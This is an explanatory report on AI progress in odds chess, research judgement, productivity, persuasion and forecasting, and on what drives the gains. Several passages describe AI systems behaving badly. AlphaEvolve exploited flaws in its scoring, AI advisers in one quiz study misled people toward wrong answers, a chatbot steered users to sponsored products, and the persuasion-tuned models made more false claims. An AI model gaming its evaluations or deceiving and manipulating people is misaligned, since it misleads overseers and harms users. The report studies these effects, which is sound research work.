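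| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each human player | Points, Leela–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| A knight | Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
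| A rook | 17 players with an average rating of about 2170 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| A queen (the human gives up a knight) | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14–20 |
| A queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drawn match |

Other grandmasters and many international masters tried the queen-for-knight challenge, but only Xiong won it. So in fast games, Leela's skill can make up for a handicap of a rook against nearly anyone, and of a queen for a knight against most grandmasters.

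Chess programs have been far stronger than people for about two decades, but *Search-contempt* (2025) reports that before 2023 even the best could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. An ordinary program is designed to assume that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a rook down, nearly every move loses against perfect play, so this assumption gives it little basis for choosing a move that a person would find difficult to answer.

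Much of the improvement came from training Leela against a program that imitates strong human players. Leela learned to keep the position complicated until its opponent made a mistake. Another chess program scored the players' accuracy in the 90-minute games. Everyone who beat Leela scored at least 97 per cent, and some people lost with scores above 90.

More time helped people a great deal. When Leela started without a rook, it performed like a player rated about 2900 in blitz, but only about 2300 in the 90-minute games. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of opponents were very different and many of those in the long games were fast-improving teenagers. But *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* also suggests that time helps, since Benjamin won his slow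 match with an extra knight. The Leela Chess Zero project now estimates that in slow chess Leela would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it starts without a rook, and about 2600 if it starts without a knight.

Small differences in resources still mattered. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reported that moving first was worth about 160 rating points to Leela when it played without a queen.

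A much better planner can beat someone with more resources, especially if it can predict their mistakes and they have little time. This is easier in chess than elsewhere because the rules never change and both sides see the whole board. Chess also allows far more practice. Leela's odds-giving versions had played over a million games by December 2025, and no planner could practise that many times against the same government.

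The human players also had to play without help. Outside chess, people can take months over a decision, consult allies and use AI of their own. Even a beginner with an extra rook and advice from an ordinary chess program would almost certainly beat Leela.

### Choosing what to do next

Anthropic has also tested whether its models can choose a good next step in research, where no program can calculate the right answer. Its staff took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed a model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

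The judge preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, to the researcher's choices 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was known to have chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions about 42 per cent of the time.

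The improvement is evidence that AI judgement is getting better, at least as rated by another AI. The models could already give a useful second opinion to a researcher who is stuck. But the figures don't show that a research team would do better if it let a model make the decisions.

Running a business is a longer test of judgement. Profit provides a clear measure of success, but a decision can take weeks to affect it, and a bankrupt firm cannot start again. In Vending-Bench, models run a simulated vending machine business that can be restarted, although real customers and suppliers may behave differently from simulated ones.

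In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its office. The shop lost money in its first month, in 2025, partly because Claude sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. That model is now very old, so the loss shows what can go wrong more than how well a current system would do.

### When a better score misses the point

A strong optimiser finds whatever raises the score, including faults in the scoring. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly with AlphaEvolve and called it a "cheating phenomenon". Some of their problems required a function never to fall below zero. The evaluator could check only a finite number of points, so a function could dip below zero between them and still pass.

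Random errors in the score can also make the chosen design look better than it is, and searching through more designs makes this worse. Suppose that many designs are equally good, but each score includes a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-scoring of ten designs will look about 1.5 points better than it is. The best of 1,000 will look about 3.2 points better, because a large error in some design's favour is more likely when there are more designs.

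An experiment at Anthropic gives a measured example of a high score that fell short of its purpose. In April 2026 the company published a project in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

share closed = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's score on its own, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a method that scored 70 would close half the gap.

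Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two people, but they designed all the experiments themselves.

However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses. In reaching 97 per cent, the agents had nearly solved the problem as people had set it, and Anthropic does not suggest that they cheated. But the purpose was to supervise much larger systems, and a person had to notice the difference because the score did not measure it.

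### Why organisations gain less than their coders

Anthropic says that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code is not always more useful. When it polled 130 research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

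Even a real gain at one stage of the work can do little for the whole organisation. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If writing code takes 40 per cent of the time needed to release a product, making it eight times faster lets a firm release products only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the firm would release products only about 1.7 times as fast. At Anthropic, engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

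In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang similarly found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Slow stages such as review and testing could explain the difference, as could extra code of little value. Either way, judging AI's effect on software firms by the amount of code written would greatly overestimate it.

AI can also speed up the slow stages. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change to its code, and estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. The checks help human reviewers but do not replace them. The company also reports that its staff, with AI help, now come up with far more ideas and projects than it can pursue, so someone still has to decide which to drop.

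## Are AI systems better than people at persuasion?

In text conversations, the best AI systems now change people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do and raise more in small donations. Most of the change in opinion fades within months, and outside paid experiments only a small share of people seem willing to chat with a campaign's bot. There is much less evidence on whether AI is better than trained people at getting someone to act against their own interests, the subject of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

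### AI against trained persuaders

The strongest evidence comes from four experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers, most of them from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

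In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a partner who argued for the proposal, either a person or an AI system, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Software picked the partner at random, and the researchers did not tell participants whether it was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the effects below are how much more participants' agreement shifted than the control group's.

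The AI persuaders were leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were instructed to persuade people with information, which an earlier study had found to work best. They moved opinions by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
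| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 (against the AI in the same experiment) |

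All of these people except the ordinary members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters and the tournament group also earned roughly £8 to £10 extra per conversation, depending on how they did compared with the AI. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, picking the ones they expected to argue best.

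The AI led on all ten, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of people.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive each person was, and no one's estimate was higher than the AI's. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. These individual estimates are weaker evidence than the group averages because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to identify one exceptional persuader with any confidence.

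### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds.

To test how much this mattered, the researchers ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words each time. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the difference was 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The test changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which matters more.

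The chat's rules may also have widened the gap. Nobody could copy and paste, which kept AI-written text out of the human replies. The human persuaders also could not type while they waited for an answer. A real campaign would let its staff paste in prepared arguments, so the result probably overstates the AI's lead over a professional with ordinary office tools.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead comes mostly from how much information it gives. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far opinions moved. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings most for the strength of its arguments and for how much participants felt they had learned. Its ratings for understanding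 the participant fell by about half as much.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies that they made fewer than five after coaching. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or had other strengths.

A lack of warmth does not seem to explain why the people were less persuasive. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones.

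Persuaders in these chats lost little by being inaccurate. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had made things up.

### From opinions to donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK, and could then donate any part of the bonus. The canvassers had worked on this cause before, and AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

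Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, though this ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

The implications for real fundraising are less clear. AppcoUK's past donors gave an average of about £36.50, presumably from their own money and mostly after talking to someone face to face. The participants were giving away pennies they had just received, and the canvassers had to work in a text chat.

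Changing someone's opinion and getting them to act also seem to be partly separate skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier pair of experiments in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Neither experiment included human persuaders for comparison.

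Different versions of the AI were best at changing opinions and at collecting signatures. Telling the AI to argue with information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but the worst of eight for collecting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies). The AI mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to get its existing supporters to act without changing anyone's opinion.

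### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. The 2,782 people who answered had kept little of the change:

| Persuader | Shift right after the conversation | Shift 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
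| People | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

Ten months later, the AI still had a lead of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). This follow-up was not part of the registered plan, but it gives some reason to doubt that participants had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so for that long.

In the donation experiment, participants got another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

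How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. A political party that wants to change how people think about immigration would have to keep talking to them, but someone who wants a signature, a bank transfer or a vote the next day needs the effect to last only a day.

Whether repeated conversations would add up is unknown. An experiment with quiz questions suggests that, for a dishonest persuader at least, repetition can backfire.

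### Persuading people at their own expense

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants answered ten two-choice quiz questions and earned money for right answers, so following bad advice could cost them money. A human or AI adviser chatted with them about each question. On about half of the questions, chosen at random, the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer. Human advisers earned money when the participant picked the answer they argued for. The AI adviser was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

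| Adviser | Right answers when the adviser argued for the right one | Right answers when the adviser argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude was therefore both more helpful and more harmful than the human advisers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform human advisers overall, though it too was better at misleading. That comparison is less exact because the human advisers came from the earlier experiment.

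The human advisers were ordinary online participants, not practised persuaders, and they wrote about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The result shows that an AI can deceive people better than an average person with a small cash incentive can, but not that it can do so better than a professional fraudster.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. Most of the decline was on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its false answers, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6. Confidently rejecting a human adviser's false answer made no such difference. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that people who notice a chatbot has misled them quickly learn to discount its advice.

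Knowing that the adviser is a machine may protect people much less. The quiz takers knew from the start that they might be talking to an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In their own experiments, participants rated the slowed AI as more humanlike than the full-speed version, yet it persuaded them less. The researchers did not test what happens when people know for certain, before a long conversation, that a machine will try to change their minds.

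*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) also found that labels disclosing a commercial motive did little. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep, from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. With the search engine, 22.4 per cent chose a sponsored book, close to the fifth expected by chance. With a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books, 61.2 per cent did, and a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce this. Because the sponsored books were picked at random, they were on average as good as the rest, so many of the people steered towards them may have lost very little.

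A quiz taker who falls for a false answer loses money while believing they are earning it. Many frauds work the same way, so any test of whether people can be persuaded to act against their own interests should include such tricks. But the quiz takers had little at stake and often no firm view. Someone asked to transfer their savings has more reason to be suspicious, more time to think, and perhaps a relative or a bank that will object.

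### Reaching voters in real campaigns

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of real candidates. According to the think tank AEI's summary, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the two previous presidential elections. The effects were larger in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect", and part of it remained a month later.

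All of these participants had signed up for a study. Campaigns first have to get people to reply, and most people don't. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had a chatbot text voters it had identified as undecided. The group said it messaged more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 replied, or about 1 per cent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Even if one in ten of those who replied had changed their vote, the chatbot would have won over about 1,000 of the more than 1.1 million people contacted.

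Taylor won easily, but this says nothing about the chatbot, because there was no comparison with similar voters who did not get the texts.

NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* gives figures from another supplier, Vector Political, which has a commercial interest in them. One of the firm's partners said that the response rate was 5 to 10 per cent, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is again about 1 per cent. Both claims could be true if the firm texts each person several times or counts only longer exchanges as conversations.

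Campaign chatbots also work differently from the AI in the experiments. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, advises campaigns to open with a sentence and a question, because voters won't read long texts. If the AI's advantage comes from packing hundreds of words of information into each reply, a chatbot that sends short texts would lose much of that advantage. It would still reply quickly and could talk to thousands of people at once, which may matter more to a campaign than a few extra points of persuasion per conversation.

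Information alone does not necessarily change votes. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions about the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about the measures, but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. It was built to inform people rather than persuade them, so this is only indirect evidence about chatbots that take sides.

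A randomised trial that measured turnout or votes in a live campaign would be far more informative than any of these figures. The campaign would have to choose some voters not to text, and few campaigns want to do this in a close race.

### When both sides have AI

Hackenburg and colleagues always had one persuader talking to one listener. In an election, both parties could use the same models. If two equally good systems reached the same voters equally often, their effects should largely cancel out, and the side with more contacts or a better case would have the advantage. None of the four experiments tested this, and the effects may not cancel out as neatly in real contests. For example, the last side to talk to a voter might have an edge because the effects fade.

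Equal access to AI might still leave someone with an advantage. The researchers point out that AI companies could decide which positions their models will argue for, and so influence contests in which both campaigns are their customers. They also note that cheap AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Which effect would be larger probably depends on how many people each campaign can reach, because campaigns differ much more in reach than in how persuasive their messages are.

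Listeners could use AI too, for example to check claims in real time. That would help against false claims, but a persuader could respond by making only true claims that favour its side, which were just as persuasive in the experiments.

### The persuasion half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading someone to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that people are already close to the limit, which now looks wrong for changing opinions. World-class debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours moved opinions by 8 to 10 points, while the AI moved them by about 13.

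The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also argues that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks, with exceptions such as chess. Persuasion by text seems to be another exception. A defender of the essay could reasonably respond that slow typing is a minor weakness, like the limited patience the essay makes some allowance for, and that prepared replies would fix much of it. An experiment that let people paste in text they had prepared could test this.

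The prediction is mostly unaffected, because it is about acts that harm the person being persuaded. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the earlier test, which used a £20 bonus, does not necessarily show whether AI could talk people into something dangerous. That objection applies even more strongly to a £1 bonus. But it doesn't explain why the AI increased donations by about three times as much as the canvassers did, since both were asking for the same easy favour.

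A proper test would need both trained human persuaders and listeners with much to lose, and neither of the two main sets of experiments had both. Hackenburg and colleagues used trained persuaders, but their listeners risked little or nothing. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, listeners lost money when they were misled, but the sums were small and the human persuaders had no training. An old model's success at misleading people in that quiz is some reason to expect that a current model could beat trained persuaders too, but I'm not confident that a direct test would confirm this.

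Researchers could run such a test without putting anyone's savings at risk. They could give participants £100 at the start of a study, then have AI systems and experienced salespeople each try to talk them into a bet that loses money on average. Participants might guard that money less carefully than their own, but they would have a hundred times as much to lose as in the donation experiment.

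## Does scaling produce these gains?

Scaling explains only part of these gains. Newer general models have usually forecast better than older ones, and larger models have usually been more persuasive. But among the strongest systems, specialised training, instructions and the software around the model can matter as much as size.

An AI system can improve in four main ways:

- **Larger training runs:** the developer uses more computation and data to train the general model.
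- **Training for the task:** the developer trains the model further on forecasting or persuasion, and rewards it for good results.
- **More computation per question:** the model reasons for longer or makes several attempts.
- **Better scaffolds and data:** the software gives the model better instructions, search tools or sources.

The effect of a model's size is hard to separate from the effects of other changes, because a new model usually differs from the previous one in several ways at once and companies often keep the details secret. A trend over time therefore shows how fast AI systems are improving, but not how much of the improvement comes from size.

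### Projected dates and what happened

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year on ForecastBench, after adjusting for question difficulty. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 0.131 (lower is better), and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101.

The institute updated the estimate in January 2026. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported an improvement of 0.015 points in a year, from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20. The superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017. At that rate, the time needed to catch up was:

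0.017 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 1.1 years

The Grok preview made its forecasts in October 2025, so this pointed to parity in about November 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The interval was wide partly because small changes in the rate change the date by many months. Closing the gap would take about 20 months at 0.010 points a year, but about ten months at 0.020.

Metaculus (2026) published its own projections in February. The table compares both sets with the results.

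| Projection | Projected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions | June 2026 | It did so in May |
| AI matches them on market questions | August 2026 | Cassi's system ranked above them by July |
| AI matches them overall | November 2026 | The institute reported likely parity in July |
| AI models pass the Metaculus community | April 2026 | They were still slightly behind in May |
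| AI models pass Metaculus's professionals | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |

The Forecasting Research Institute's projected dates were, if anything, slightly too late. But it projected when scores would be equal, which is a harder standard than the "statistically indistinguishable" result announced in July.

In October, the institute quoted two conflicting predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. The forecaster Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The results show that Cowen was much closer on short-term questions.

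Metaculus's projection is for single models that all use the same simple prompt. Its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports that, on one version of its leaderboard, the professionals scored 36.00 (higher is better), the community 22.38 and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, 19.54. Metaculus estimates that the best models gain about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, a model would match the professionals about 18 months after Opus 4.5's release in November 2025, in mid-2027. The bots that nearly tied with the professionals in 2026 were a team of ten, most of which used elaborate scaffolds, so their result does not show that the projection was wrong.

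Progress in those team contests was uneven. A straight line through the first four seasons shows the bots falling further behind, yet less than a year later they had almost caught up. Metaculus notes that chance variation was large enough that the bots' true level could have been about −15 in all four seasons.

People also underestimated the bots. In July 2026, Alexander reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15 per cent chance of winning that summer's Metaculus Cup, which a bot then won. One miss is only weak evidence that forecasters tend to underestimate bots.

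### Why the line has to bend

If scores kept falling by 0.016 points a year from GPT-4.5's 0.101, they would reach zero by about mid-2031. Progress has to slow before then unless every question becomes fully predictable.

The table uses a simple model to show how strongly future gains depend on the irreducible error. The model assumes that the error above this floor shrinks by the same fraction every 23 months, the time between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The projections start from the scores of 0.131 and 0.101 and use two invented floors.

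| Assumed floor | Score in early 2027 | Score in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a straight line) | 0.071 | 0.041 |
| 0.04 | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| 0.07 | 0.086 | 0.078 |

In October 2025 the superforecasters' score was 0.081. If AI's score has a floor of 0.04, AI would match them in early 2027 and then pull well ahead. With a floor of 0.07, AI would not match them until about 2028 and would never lead by much. Both curves pass through the same two early scores, so we can't tell from those scores which floor is right.

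AI systems likely reached parity in July 2026, earlier than either curve predicts. This is slight evidence against a high floor, but the systems that caught up had search tools and scaffolds that GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 lacked, so the comparison is not like for like.

Tests of other abilities show a similar flattening. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the scores developers can reach with a given amount of training computation follow an S-shaped curve, so each tenfold increase in computation eventually adds less than the one before. Better training methods can still raise scores without more computation. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that progress in forecasting could speed up before it slows down.

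### How much comes from the general model

ForecastBench has a separate leaderboard for models without tools, extra training or market prices. On its market questions, the best models were improving by 0.036 points a year, more than twice the rate for models that could see the prices. Even an old model can score well by copying a price, which hides much of the progress in the models' own forecasts. The faster rate is good evidence that general models are becoming better forecasters, though it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes in training.

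Li and colleagues found much less benefit on their 3,000 Polymarket questions. The 32-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model did significantly better than the 7-billion version (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the smaller version was worse than the base rate and the larger one only about matched it. None of four comparisons between Claude models showed a significant gain from a newer or larger model, and Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than Opus 4.1.

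Without news searches, the Claude models may all have been close to the limit of how well later events can be predicted from their training data. If so, a larger model would have done little better. The result therefore doesn't show that scaling has stopped helping systems that can search for information.

### Training on questions with known answers

A developer can also train a model specifically to forecast by giving it past questions and rewarding good answers. Human-written questions are scarce, and most have yes-or-no answers, which a model can often get right through bad reasoning.

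In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write questions from about 248,000 news articles dated June 2023 to April 2025. One model wrote up to three questions per article, such as who would become prime minister of a country by a certain date. Another discarded unclear questions and removed hints about the answers, leaving 52,183 questions, about 7 per cent of those generated.

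The filtering was essential because more than 40 per cent of the selected questions contained the answer in their text, and a model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with about 8 billion parameters. For each question, it produced eight answers, each with a probability q of being right. The training made answers with above-average rewards more likely in future. The rewards were:

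right answer: 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]

wrong answer: −q²

A right answer given with 10 per cent confidence scores 1.19, and a wrong one scores −0.01. Without the extra point for being right, the right answer would score 0.19. When Chandak and colleagues left out the extra point, the model answered "Unknown" about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent when they included it. The extra point does not encourage overconfidence, because it is the same whatever confidence the model states, so the average reward is still highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

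In a smaller experiment with 20,000 questions, this kind of training raised the share of right answers from 19.3 to 22.4 per cent. The model's score on the part of the reward in square brackets (or −q² for wrong answers) rose from −0.009 to 0.086, where higher is better. The untrained model could have scored 0.037 (0.193²) by giving every answer 19.3 per cent confidence, so correcting its general overconfidence would explain only about half of the gain. The rest required better answers or a better sense of which answers were likely to be right.

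On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the fully trained model scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about 15 times its size. The trained model also gave the most correct answers of any model tested on 86 questions from FutureX, a separate benchmark. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it beat larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, but GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better. Training for the task can therefore make up for a large difference in size, though not in every comparison. Chandak and colleagues also found that results kept improving as they added training questions.

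Forecasting companies report similar gains with larger models. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on forecasting and raised its score on past Metaculus questions from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic ran this test itself, and success on past questions does not always carry over to new ones.

### More attempts and better scaffolds

In a Metaculus survey of bot developers in autumn 2025, prize winners used about 28 language-model calls per question, and the others used about seven. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 for the lower-ranked winners. More computation probably helped, but the better developers may simply have been willing to spend more.

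Averaging several forecasts helps only as far as their errors differ. If each forecast has the same typical error and any two errors have a correlation of r, then averaging n forecasts leaves this share of the original squared error:

r + (1 − r)/n

When forecast errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging four forecasts cuts the squared error by 30 per cent, and averaging an unlimited number would cut it by only 40 per cent. This fits the spring 2026 tournament, where the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

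Scaffolds have made a large difference too. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question. General models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was worth roughly 6 to 12 months of progress, and Metaculus estimated nine. That estimate is probably a little high, because the five best bots were partly lucky. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concluded that scaffolds matter much more once every developer uses a leading model.

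Some of the gain comes from using other people's forecasts. Cassi's system compares its answer with the market price and reconsiders if the two are far apart. This step improved its Brier score on ForecastBench by nearly 0.01, equivalent to about eight months of progress, but it doesn't help on questions without a market.

A simple scaffold can also be enough. In January 2026, xAI tied with Cassi by giving Grok search tools and a programming tool, then averaging eight forecasts.

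General models remain somewhat behind specialised forecasting systems. Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander put the gap at about six months and expected general models to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. Some people in the field had told him in July that even nine months was too low. Both figures are rough, but they suggest a specialised system loses its advantage fairly quickly unless its developers keep improving it.

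### Size and training in persuasion

Researchers have isolated the effect of model size more directly for persuasion. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reported three experiments from 2025 with 76,977 people in the UK. In most of the conversations, one of 19 language models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

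| Change to the AI | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the original training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the AI information about the listener | 0.43 |

If persuasiveness rises by 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in computation, it would take about 160 times as much computation to match the 3.50-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI got that gain by training the model further after the original run, using methods it has not published. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

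The effect of size was clearest among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, where each tenfold increase in size added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained with their own methods, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Size may still help those models, but differences in training make the effect hard to see.

The 2.32-point gain came from both training and extra computation. The AI wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model chose the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate earlier successful conversations had no clear effect.

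More persuasive versions were often less accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's. Among models with the same conversation training, larger ones were more accurate, so size alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

The false claims were probably a side effect of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A developer might therefore be able to build an AI that is both persuasive and accurate, but has no reason to expect accuracy if they reward only persuasion.

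Combining the most effective methods would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version tested. About 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate. These are short-term effects, and opinions later moved part of the way back.

### Who can build such systems

The claim that scaling keeps making AI better at these tasks holds up fairly well if scaling includes training on the tasks and using more computation per question. The claim that whoever pays for the largest training run will have the best forecaster or persuader is much weaker.

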